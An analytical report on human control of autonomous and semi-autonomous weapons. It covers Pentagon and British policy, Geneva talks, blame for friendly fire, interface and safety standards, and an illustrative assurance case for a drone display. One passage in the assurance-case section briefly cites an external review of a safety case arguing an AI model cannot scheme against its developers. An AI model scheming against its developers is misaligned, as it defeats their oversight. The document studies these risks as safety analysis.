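Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons, and software that only recommends targets. He also asked whether adversaries might trick American weapons into hitting friendly soldiers or local civilians, since the United States could lose its bases in an allied country after such an incident.

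The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting more of the rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also requires systems to allow supervision, give the people in charge adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene or end an engagement. If applied strictly, these requirements could rule out drones like those near Bakhmut, which had no link at all. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

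The draft would write the existing review process into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The Pentagon could then no longer weaken those rules simply by rewriting its directive. But the Arms Control Association notes that the office that would check whether weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

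Another provision would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help because inquiries usually study only attacks that went wrong. Weapons would also have to record how they selected their targets, which could show why the software chose the vehicle, but investigators would also need to know what was on the operator's display. These proposals will take effect only if Congress enacts them.

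The same draft recommends a robotics and autonomous systems command. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a similar plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new unified command, but the officials in charge say that Hegseth can delegate existing powers as necessary if it doesn't. The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly. Its published wording doesn't mention human judgement, although a single command could be a good place to set common training and rules for operators.

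### How much human control is enough?

People who want meaningful human control of each attack argue that only people can be responsible for carrying out the legal duties, and that the relevant facts can change until the last moment. A person who lacks the facts, the time to consider them or a way to stop the attack can't carry out those duties. Supporters conclude that someone must have all three in every attack.

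DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control. The definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of academics, requires "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", enough time to deliberate and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. An operator who sees only the video does not meet the awareness requirement whenever the patrol is out of frame.

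However, no soldier has full awareness, and a gun crew can't call back a shell. DiNapoli also notes that at least 30 countries already use autonomous or semi-autonomous defences. Supporters can reply that a shell lands where a person aimed it and doesn't choose among the objects there. They can also ask for less than full awareness. The definition from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires only enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and doesn't require the ability to intervene. This definition is more practical, but it may not help the patrol, since an attack that endangers friendly soldiers can still be lawful.

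In the 2016 chapter *Staying in the Loop*, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey grades levels of human control by how the person and the machine divide the choice of target.

| Level | Who chooses | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before any attack | The operator finds the vehicle, considers its surroundings and decides |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | The operator picks one of three marked vehicles |
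| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | The operator approves the boxed vehicle |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | The drone attacks unless the operator stops it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks alone | The drone needs nothing from the operator |

Sharkey argues that people reason better when they have to examine a target themselves, and that they tend to accept a target a machine has already chosen. Level 3 is therefore prone to automation bias, and a short time limit at level 4 makes the bias worse. Sharkey would accept level 1, and level 2 if the person really deliberates about each target.

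The experiments described earlier support this only in part, since trained people resisted wrong advice much better than the public did. The levels also leave out what the person can see. An operator who finds the vehicle without help may still miss the patrol, while an operator at level 3 might notice the patrol because the software draws its position on the video. Sharkey could answer that level 1 requires awareness of the surroundings as well as a free choice of target. That is a good answer, but it means that level 1's advantage comes mostly from the awareness, which a designer could also provide at level 3.

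In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes that commanders record their decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive", modeled on the advance care directives patients use to state what treatment they want if they later can't speak for themselves. Devitt reasons that people can be responsible for actions they authorized earlier, and that some operations are too fast, or too slow, for anyone to stay well informed throughout. Deciding in advance may also lead to better decisions, since a commander could have an hour to think when an operator would have only five seconds.

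The medical comparison is imperfect because patients mainly accept risks to themselves, while a commander who signs a directive for a weapon accepts risks for a family that never agreed to them. The commander also can't foresee everything that will happen in the ditch, but Devitt's approach can address this by adding conditions to the directive. These might forbid an attack whenever a friendly symbol is within 100 metres or the map is too old, and software could check both faster than a person. The conditions wouldn't protect a family that nobody had put on the map, so advance control works best where unreported people are unlikely.

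**Judgement across the whole engagement.** Deveraux argues that people always control these weapons, because people design them, assign their missions and decide where and when to use them. On this view, policy should spell out what commanders and staff must do before activating a weapon. Deveraux borrows a principle from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, that judgement is appropriate if the weapon's use follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

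The practical proposals are more specific than the directive. Operators would need a formal qualification, modelled on the one for soldiers who help direct artillery and air strikes. Battalions or brigades could release the less controversial weapons, while a division or higher headquarters would control those sent deep into enemy territory. Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. Deveraux suggests the Pentagon could also bar autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. In the drone example, that rule might leave the decision about the vehicle to the operator.

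If people are always in control, however, calling a weapon "controlled" no longer distinguishes good control from bad. Deveraux's checklist partly addresses this, since a staff that skipped it would not have exercised appropriate judgement. But early checks go out of date. Planning and a last look at the scene serve different purposes, so an army that can do both has little reason to choose between them.

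DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting, and argues that American practice already comes close. The case rests partly on a gap in the directive, which covers weapons but not separate software that recommends targets. In 2020 the US Army tested three linked systems that compiled sensor data, produced target coordinates and matched targets to weapons. The directive covered none of them because they weren't weapons. An operator might therefore receive a carefully reviewed drone and a target from software that had no such review.

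DiNapoli proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". This test does not require an ability to intervene, which DiNapoli thinks would be unreasonably narrow and inconsistent with how states already use defensive weapons. An operator who approves the vehicle has shaped the outcome, but does not understand it without knowing that the warhead will also hit the patrol. The requirement to understand makes the test more demanding than it first appears, and it applies directly to what the display shows. The test would be better if it also required preserving an abort command wherever practical.

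### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed these ideas for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 an expert group agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. By 2023 it was recommending that states limit a weapon's targets and how long, where and at what scale it operates, and that they train its operators. These measures resemble what Devitt and Deveraux want commanders to settle beforehand.

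The group has not agreed on what control means. According to Deveraux, Russia said in 2024 that "meaningful human control" had no general relation to law and only politicized the discussion. The United States has also repeatedly rejected the phrase. DiNapoli thinks American officials have sometimes read "control" too narrowly, as if it meant steering the weapon by hand. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty.

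The members discussed the subject again at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, where some states opposed opening negotiations. Work is due to continue to 2028. Meanwhile, the existing duties of distinction, precaution and cancellation apply to every attack, however governments describe the operator's role.

### Responsibility for a fact the operator could not see

An operator who honestly did not know about the family would rarely be guilty of a war crime, since these crimes generally require intent and knowledge. The operator could still face discipline for carelessness, though whether that would be fair depends on why the operator missed the family.

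| Why the operator missed the family | Who bears most of the responsibility |
|---|---|
| The map showed them clearly, and the operator had time but didn't look | The operator |
| The operator had to review more targets than one person could | The commander who assigned the work |
| Headquarters knew about them but didn't pass it on | The commander and staff |
| The display hid them or showed an old position as current | The designer, and the officials who accepted the display |
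| Nobody could reasonably have known | Possibly no individual |

Armed forces don't always divide the blame this way. DiNapoli uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame whoever was operating a machine when it failed. The term compares the operator to the front of a car, which takes the impact in a crash.

In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew in its first report and later charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touchscreen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, another station could take over the steering without permission from the station in control, and the crew became confused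 about which station had control. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have faced consequences.

A collision is different from an attack, but the same thing could easily happen to a drone operator, whose approval is recorded under their name.

Commanders can be responsible for their own decisions and for failing to stop subordinates' crimes. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to require investigations of unintended engagements and to share the lessons with designers and trainers, much as it does for aviation accidents. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, write that the June order places accountability for AI within the military chain of command. However, the order's paragraph on accountability is about free speech, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't specify who is responsible for a mistaken attack.

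Designers are harder to hold liable in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government did not. A company could lose this protection if it knew its display hid nearby symbols and did not tell the government. The White House wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under such contracts, a manufacturer that found a display flaw after delivery would have to persuade the Pentagon to act.

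The state's responsibility depends least on any of this. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The family's relatives would not have to prove which officer or engineer was at fault, but they would still have to show that the attack broke the law and find a government or court willing to hear the claim. The relatives of a friendly patrol could not rely on the same rule, because the protocol's protections for civilians don't cover soldiers killed by their own side.

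## What do existing standards require of the interface?

Under American law, a contractor sued over a faulty display can often defend itself by showing that the display met the government's specifications. Those specifications draw on several kinds of documents, some much more binding than others.

Policy binds the armed forces. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the British one is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. A technical standard usually binds a manufacturer only if the contract cites it. The most relevant standards are the American military's MIL-STD-882E, on system safety, and MIL-STD-1472, on human engineering, and NATO's STANAG 4586, on drone control. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts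 Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) and publications from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, contain advice for engineers. Two research institutes, UNIDIR in Geneva and SIPRI in Stockholm, have made recommendations to governments.

| Document | Force | Edition | Whom it binds | What bears on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy | January 2023; update ordered in June 2026 | The Department of Defense | A clear interface that shows the weapon's status |
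| JSP 936 | Binding policy | Version 1.1, November 2024 | Ministry of Defence staff who develop or use AI | Meaningful human control |
| MIL-STD-882E | Contract standard | 2012, amended 2023 | Weapons programmes, and contractors through their contracts | Analysis and formal acceptance of hazards |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Contract standard | Revision H, 2020 | Contractors, through their contracts | Displays that support the user's decisions |
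| STANAG 4586 | Contract standard | Edition 4, 2017 | NATO members that have agreed to implement it, and contractors through their contracts | Connections between drone, control station, command networks and operator |
| US safety precepts | Safety guidance | August 2021 | Nobody directly | Friendly fire, aborts and lost links |
| ISO/TR 9241-810 and ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary guidance | 2020 and 2024 | Nobody, unless a contract cites them | Sharing and transferring control |
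| UNIDIR and SIPRI reports | Expert recommendation | 2022 and 2020 | Nobody | Interfaces, training and the ability to intervene |

A contract usually names a particular edition, so a manufacturer may still be working to an old one after a newer one appears.

### The interface clause of Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense requires interfaces that let operators "make informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by making clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the machine will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

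A drone's video display could have all of these features and still not show the patrol. It could show that the drone has locked on to the vehicle, that the link is good and that the operator must press a button to approve, and it could have an obvious abort button. The operator would know what the drone is doing and how to stop it, but would not see the patrol, which is the reason to abort.

Whether this display complies depends on what "informed" means. On a narrow reading, an operator is informed if the interface has those three features. On a broader reading, the operator also has to know the important facts about the attack, including that the warhead will hit friendly soldiers. The broader reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but it would be harder to enforce because the directive does not specify how much an operator has to know.

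The directive's definition of failure supports the broader reading. Designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which include human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". Under the directive, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. Killing the patrol would be an unintended engagement, so a display that often let operators overlook friendly soldiers would be hard to justify. But the directive doesn't define an acceptable level.

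Some camera-guided weapons may fall outside the interface clause. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives wire-guided munitions as an example. An FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact, particularly one on a fibre-optic cable, could plausibly be exempt, even though its pilot depends on the forward camera throughout the attack. If the manufacturer added terminal guidance, the drone would become a semi-autonomous weapon and the clause would apply.

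The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, and this exclusion might cover a tablet map of friendly positions. The video display would then have to meet the clause, but the map, the only display showing the patrol, would not. CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system itself. If the Pentagon adopted that definition in its update, the directive could cover more of the displays operators rely on.

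The armed services must apply the interface clause to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, top officials must also verify the interface before fielding. Before formal development, they must check that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The drone in the patrol example is exempt from this review because its operator selects the vehicle, so the directive's most explicit check on danger to people near the target does not apply to it.

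The services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement. The training must cover the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what the enemy might do. For an FPV drone, it should cover what happens when jamming breaks the link after lock-on.

Written policy does not guarantee compliance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's report, published in October. Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. This is a reason to check the product as well as the paperwork, although it doesn't establish that any particular drone has a bad interface.

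### Human control in British policy

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" a recommended one. But the UK Ministry of Defence calls the document in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the tools for applying it are still under development. Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A drone programme could therefore have a known shortcoming and a plan to correct it, but the plan would not protect a patrol until the shortcoming was corrected.

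The policy relies on meaningful human control, exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry does not publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, because compliance depends on how a system works, not on what it does. An approval button alone would therefore not show that a drone complies. A reviewer would have to consider whether the operator's involvement suits the attack, and could reasonably ask how the operator learns about nearby soldiers.

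The ministry also accepts that a programme can achieve human control by changing the wider system around a weapon. For the patrol drone, this could mean adding a navigator, as in a P1-SUN crew, which might be cheaper than redesigning the pilot's goggles.

JSP 936 has a chapter on teams of people and AI, with sections on human-centred design and training. It also lists JSP 912, a separate policy on human factors in defence systems. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version would be due by November 2026.

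### Displays and connections in contract standards

MIL-STD-1472 covers the design of equipment for the people who use it, from the reach of a control to the layout of a screen. Successive editions have required displays to give users the information they need to act or decide, and to leave out the rest. An operator deciding whether to attack needs to know a patrol's position, but designers who have defined the operator's task as recognizing a vehicle might see that information as clutter.

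The result therefore depends heavily on the task analysis, a list of the user's steps and decisions that designers draw up before laying out the screen. If nobody lists "check for friendly units" as a step, a designer can follow the standard and still leave the patrol off the screen.

The standard has also long required that a display's failure be obvious to the user. This matters for maps because a frozen map can look exactly like one on which nobody has moved.

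STANAG 4586 is meant to let one country's control station work with another country's drone. It defines the station's connections to the drone, to military command networks and to the operator. The connection to command networks could bring the patrol's position into the control station, but designers would still have to decide whether to show it on the video, on a separate map or only when the operator opens a menu.

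The ISO documents do not focus on weapons. ISO/TR 9241-810 is a technical report on the ergonomics of robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, so it informs designers without setting requirements. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including whether a person can observe the system's state and how control passes between person and machine. It could help a designer plan the handover to terminal guidance. ISO has also begun work on ISO/IEC 42105, guidance for human oversight of AI.

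### The American safety precepts

The Department of Defense deals much more directly with friendly fire in its 2021 safety guide, which updates one from 2007. The guide consists of short principles called precepts, each with examples and advice. Programmes should record any departure from a precept and get approval from the official responsible for accepting risk. The guide cites paragraphs from the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which has since been replaced. The guide does not aim to cover human factors fully, so designers also need a standard such as MIL-STD-1472.

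The guide recommends that whoever controls an unmanned system have adequate information for the mission, including intelligence, the rules of engagement and the distance from other systems and users. It also recommends connecting unmanned systems to the wider battle management system, which would give them a common operational picture similar to the tactical picture in the patrol example. When a system selects a target, sensor and situational data should carry a time stamp. This could show the operator that the patrol's position is ten seconds old.

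Another precept is to minimize the chance of firing on friendly forces. In one of the guide's examples, a controller mistakenly requests permission to attack friendly troops, and a commander who recognizes them refuses.

The guide also recommends that firing a weapon require at least two separate messages in the correct order, each produced by a separate action. The P1-SUN interceptor's separate orders to follow and to strike already work somewhat like this. Requiring two actions helps prevent an accidental press or a corrupted signal from firing a weapon. It offers much less protection when the operator doesn't know about the patrol, because that operator will deliberately perform both.

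A less prominent suggestion, that designers consider giving commands that affect safety a "time of validity", may be more useful in fast attacks. An approval could then expire after, say, five seconds if the drone had not begun its final approach. The operator would have to look again before approving the attack again, which would reduce the risk of relying on old information.

Operators should be able to abort a mission where appropriate and feasible. The abort function should be separate from the AI software and may need its own command path so that one fault can't disable both. If the link unexpectedly fails for a set time, the system should switch to a safe state and the display should alert the operator immediately.

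FPV drones that keep diving after they lose the link seem to conflict with this advice. But the guide defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable in the circumstances, and it gives "weapons armed" as an example while a system is attacking a target. A programme could therefore argue that continuing the dive is safe. That argument might be reasonable over an empty field, but not with the patrol nearby.

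The guide comes closest to dealing with attention in its advice on command and control. It recommends that designers put critical tasks first when an operator manages several unmanned systems, and that the system detect when the operator's performance is getting worse. Eye tracking could be one way to detect this, although the experiments described earlier show how hard it is to infer what people know from where they look.

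### The patrol as a hazard under MIL-STD-882E

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, which sets out how to identify hazards, assess them and decide who may accept the remaining risk. In the patrol case, the accident to prevent is the warhead killing friendly soldiers. Possible causes include an operator approving the attack without seeing the soldiers, a broken radio, an old position on the map and an abort command that arrives too late.

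The standard has four severity categories, from catastrophic to negligible. An accident that could kill someone is catastrophic, so this hazard belongs in the highest category even if it might kill only one soldier.

**Probability.** The standard rates how likely an accident is during the life of an item. A one-way attack drone makes only one attack, so its lifetime risk is the risk per attack. Suppose that friendly soldiers are out of frame but within range of the warhead in one attack out of 200, and that the attack kills someone whenever the operator misses them. If the operator misses them half the time, the chance of a fatal accident is

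1/200 × 1/2 = 1/400

An appendix to the standard suggests numerical limits for each probability level. The table applies them to three rates of missing the patrol.

| Hidden patrols the operator misses | Chance of a fatal accident per attack | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 400 | Occasional | High |
| 5% | 1 in 4,000 | Remote | Serious |
| 0.01% | 1 in 2,000,000 | Improbable | Medium |

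Operators would have to miss fewer than one hidden patrol in 5,000 to bring the risk down to medium through vigilance alone. In the virtual-reality experiment with target boxes, soldiers missed about one civilian in eight, even though they expected civilians to appear. No plausible amount of training would reduce misses that much, so the programme would have to change the weapon or its display, or keep the weapon away from friendly troops.

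The rating also determines who can approve the weapon. Normally only a service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk, whereas a programme manager can accept a medium one. Classifying the hazard honestly would therefore bring the display problem to someone with the power to delay the drone.

**Software control category.** The standard assigns software a criticality index based on how much control it has and how severe an accident could be, because engineers can't estimate the chance of a software error as they can the chance of a worn part breaking. The index determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the software, with 1 the most demanding level. For a hazard that could kill the patrol, the main possibilities are as follows.

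| What the software does | Control category | Criticality index | Required rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers the drone when nothing can stop it in time | 1, autonomous | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Steers the drone while an independent safeguard can still stop it | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | Same as above |
| Displays a warning on which the operator must act immediately | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | Same as above |
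| Proposes a target and waits for approval, with several independent safeguards | 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| Provides information that influences a decision, when no operator action is needed to prevent the accident | 4, influential | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |

Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" based on who selects the target, but the control category of the same name depends on whether anything can intervene before an accident. A drone that is semi-autonomous under the directive can therefore have category 1 software in the last instant of its dive.

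Category 3 requires redundant, independent protection against the hazard. Having a person approve each attack does not meet that requirement if the operator sees only the vehicle and the software's box, because the operator cannot then independently check whether friendly soldiers are nearby. If the only protection is a warning on the operator's display, and a missing or late warning could let the soldiers die, the warning software belongs in category 2. Its criticality index is then 1, so engineers have to analyse the code as well as the design.

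Even rigorous work on the code could miss the fault in the patrol case, because it lies in the requirements, which never included a warning about friendly soldiers outside the frame. The camera, target box and map may all work as designed. Analysts therefore need to establish what the operator must know before they check whether the software meets its specification.

**Reducing the risk.** The standard ranks remedies from most to least effective, and the Department of Defense repeats the ranking in its guide. For the patrol, they could be:

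1. Eliminate the hazard, by choosing a warhead that can't hurt anyone 40 metres away.
2. Alter the design, by placing friendly positions on the video itself.
3. Add a safety device, such as software that blocks approval when a friendly symbol is too close or the map is too old.
4. Add a warning that the operator can see or hear while watching the video.
5. Rely on procedures and training, such as a rule to check the map before every attack.

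Instructing operators to "look at the map" is the weakest remedy, although it is probably the quickest and cheapest to introduce. Software that blocks an attack near a friendly symbol is stronger, but it won't protect a patrol whose radio has failed unless it also responds when a known unit stops reporting. It may also block an attack because an old symbol remains on the map after the soldiers have left.

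The ranking does not fully account for what happens if a weapon fails to attack, as when a blocked interceptor lets a Shahed drone through. A programme should therefore estimate the dangers of both attacking and failing to attack before setting the limits of an automatic block.

The standard also requires programmes to keep a record of hazards throughout a system's life. People outside the engineering team need to see that record too. Patriot crews, for example, never learned of the misclassifications that earlier tests had exposed.

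### Recommendations from UNIDIR and SIPRI

In a 2022 report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Ioana Puscas examined human-machine interfaces in autonomous weapons. Puscas cautions that good interface design can't secure human control by itself. Operators also need suitable training, and designers need to understand how people will use the weapon under pressure. For a drone programme, this would mean involving pilots early in the design and watching them use the display when they are tired or have several targets.

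A 2020 joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross groups practical controls into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment and requirements for human-machine interaction. For example, a commander could limit the drone to certain targets and a short flight, keep friendly soldiers out of the area, and make sure someone can supervise and stop the attack.

This approach doesn't rely on the display to solve every problem, but the operator will still depend heavily on the interface wherever a commander can't keep other people out of the area.

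### Needs the documents cover

Directive 3000.09's strongest requirements cover training and showing what the machine is doing. It does not require making sure that the operator has noticed a danger. A manufacturer could meet every explicit requirement in the interface clause by putting the patrol's symbol on a clear, accurate map, even if operators rarely looked at the map during an attack.

The directive also fails to guarantee the operator a minimum time to decide, although it limits how long an engagement may last.

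The directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant staff can audit, but it does not explicitly require a weapon to record what the operator's screen showed or when the operator pressed the button.

A hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E can fill some of these gaps for an individual weapon. If analysts conclude that the drone needs a warning about nearby friendly units, the programme can make that warning a contract requirement. In the table below, "required" means the directive states the need explicitly, and "implied" means the need follows from a broader duty. The safety precepts are only recommendations.

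| What the operator needs | Directive 3000.09 | US safety precepts |
|---|---|---|
| Information about who is near the target | Implied: decisions must be "informed", but the interface clause doesn't mention nearby people | Recommended: mission information and a shared operational picture |
| Attention secured | Absent | Implied: common warnings, priority for critical tasks and detection of declining performance |
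| Time to act | Implied: no minimum time | Implied: timely information and adequate time to regain control |
| Working abort | Required for operator-supervised weapons; implied when the operator selects the target | Recommended where appropriate and feasible |
| Clear mode display | Required | Recommended, with an immediate alert if the link fails |
| Training | Required, with certification | Recommended: only qualified, trained and authorized operators |
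| Records of the decision | Implied: staff must be able to audit the technology and data sources | Implied: time stamps on the data used to select targets |

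## What would an assurance case for a camera-based interface have to show?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A display can comply with Directive 3000.09 without being safe enough, so the case has to show that operators who use the display stop the attack when a patrol is too close.

Weapons programmes already analyse hazards with methods such as MIL-STD-882E, but *Beyond Human Error*, from the CRUSER robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that these methods fall short when people and advanced machines work as a team. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) point out in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on how well the equipment performs rather than on how well it works with its operators.

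### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common structure for assurance cases. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "the display is safe", and break it into narrower claims until they can test each one. The results of the tests and analyses are the evidence, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim.

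Suppose a manufacturer claims that operators will know about the patrol. Its evidence is that the map showed the patrol's symbol in all 50 test flights, and its argument is that operators look at the map before they approve an attack. The evidence may be sound, but the claim is false if hurried operators keep watching the video instead of checking the map. Engineers call such an objection a defeater. The Department of Defense recommends that programmes write down possible defeaters and answer them.

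*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives examples of faulty arguments about small drones. One is that a drone will receive a signal in the air because it receives one on the ground. Another is that a quadcopter will complete a mission because a fixed-wing drone did.

Outsiders may be better at finding defeaters than the people who wrote the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes reviewers who wrote "counter-cases" to Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. One objection was that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying what that involved in practice. The same objection would apply to a drone manufacturer that wrote only "a human approves every attack".

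### Five claims about the patrol

The case below is an illustration and not an existing standard. Its main claim is that trained operators, using the drone within stated limits, will go ahead with fewer than 1 percent of attacks in which a friendly unit is outside the camera frame but within range of the warhead. If such a unit is present in one attack out of 200, as assumed earlier, that would mean fewer than one fatal mistake in 20,000 attacks. Five narrower claims support it:

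1. The facts the operator needs reach the display.
2. Operators notice those facts in time.
3. Operators tell right targets from wrong ones.
4. A stop command works until a stated moment.
5. The system fails safely when the video, map or link degrades.

Small weaknesses add up. Suppose the patrol's position reaches the display in 99 percent of attacks, operators notice it in 95 percent of those, they draw the right conclusion 98 percent of the time, and their stop order works 97 percent of the time. The share of patrols they save is

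0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.894

The drone would still attack beside nearly 11 percent of hidden patrols. Saving 99 percent of hidden patrols would require each of the four steps to succeed about 99.75 percent of the time.

### Do the facts reach the display?

Engineers could test the position display by having soldiers carry their normal radios through ditches, woods and villages, and comparing each symbol on the display with the soldier's true position. They should report the result as a number, such as the share of positions that were less than two seconds old and accurate to within five metres.

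Bryant and Smith's experiment gives a good reason not to let a manufacturer simply cite an existing military target for how often a map must update. They chose a ten-second delay partly because military exercises had treated ten seconds as a target for timely updates, yet the delay still led people to shoot more friendly forces. They also noted that real networks at the time typically lagged by several minutes.

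Radio tests provide no evidence about people without radios, so the case has to protect them through limits on where the drone may attack.

### Do operators notice in time?

There is some evidence that a map of friendly forces need not overload people. In *An experiment on the utility of blue force tracker*, two section commanders and eight soldiers carried out simple missions, half of them with such a map. The map was effective and added no mental workload. But two commanders are a very small sample, and a low workload doesn't prove that anyone noticed what the map showed, since an operator who never looks at it will have a low workload too.

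The evidence on the other side is stronger. For example, soldiers missed civilians in the virtual-reality experiment, and an officer on the Vincennes didn't check the altitude readout.

Adding a warning isn't enough by itself. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through an imaginary AI system that recommends landing orders to air traffic controllers. A recommendation doesn't help the controllers if they can't understand it in time, and if this keeps happening, they may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it. Similarly, if a drone sounded an alarm for every friendly symbol on the map, its operators could learn to dismiss the alarm, so the evidence should include how often it sounds when nobody is in danger.

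### Do operators tell right targets from wrong ones?

The West Point cadets described earlier kept most of their correct answers when an AI gave wrong advice, which suggests that trained people can resist a bad recommendation. The main evidence against this comes from Holbrook and colleagues, who found that most participants changed their answer when a robot disagreed at random. The robot's agreement was also random, but participants who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 percent more confident. Operators' confidence in their targets is therefore poor evidence that the targets were right.

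A better test would measure how often operators reject the software's box when it is drawn round the wrong object, as it should be in some trials. Operators also have to judge when a friendly unit is too close, so the test should also vary the patrol's distance from the vehicle.

### Does the stop command work?

Engineers can measure how late an abort command still works by testing a real drone with an inert warhead. They would send the command later and later in the dive, at different speeds and in different winds, and record the last moment at which the drone still turns far enough away to spare the patrol. The manufacturer should then state a somewhat earlier moment as the deadline for aborting, and the display should show when that deadline has passed.

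Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to be able to intervene in time and deactivate an autonomous weapon. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes a person's ability to intervene from whether intervening is feasible in the situation. Even a skilled, alert operator with full authority can't save the patrol if the drone is half a second from impact.

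The most serious objection is that the link between operator and drone may work for 99 percent of flying time but fail mostly in the last few seconds, when the drone drops behind a building or comes close to an enemy jammer. An average over the whole flight would hide these failures, so the case would have to show the share of abort commands that get through during the dive, under jamming as strong as crews expect.

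### Does the system fail safely?

The Department of Defense recommends failure path testing, in which testers deliberately cause faults and check that the system handles them in a controlled way. Testers could set the patrol drone's video, map and link each to work, lag or stop. Of the 27 combinations, 26 include a fault, and starting each of those at four points in the flight makes 104 cases. In every case, the display should show the operator what has failed, and the drone should do what its manual specifies.

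Even a full set of tests can miss faults that come and go, like those in the Gettysburg's identification equipment. A map that freezes for six seconds and then recovers could mislead a drone operator in the same way.

The case must also specify the safe response to a lost link for each use of the weapon. Turning away is usually right for an attack drone near friendly troops, but it could be wrong for an interceptor chasing a Shahed.

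### The hidden-friendly test

The claims about noticing, judging and stopping all depend on what operators do under pressure, so one experiment can test them together. Trained operators would carry out simulated attacks using the real display. Most of the attacks would be ordinary, and a few would be of the other kinds in the table.

| Trial | What the camera shows | What the map shows | Right decision |
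|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | An enemy vehicle | Nobody else nearby | Attack |
| Hidden patrol | An enemy vehicle | A friendly patrol 40 metres from it | Stop |
| Distant patrol | An enemy vehicle | A friendly patrol 300 metres from it | Attack |
| Error visible only on camera | Soldiers surrendering, or a tractor in the target box | A hostile vehicle, nobody else nearby | Stop |

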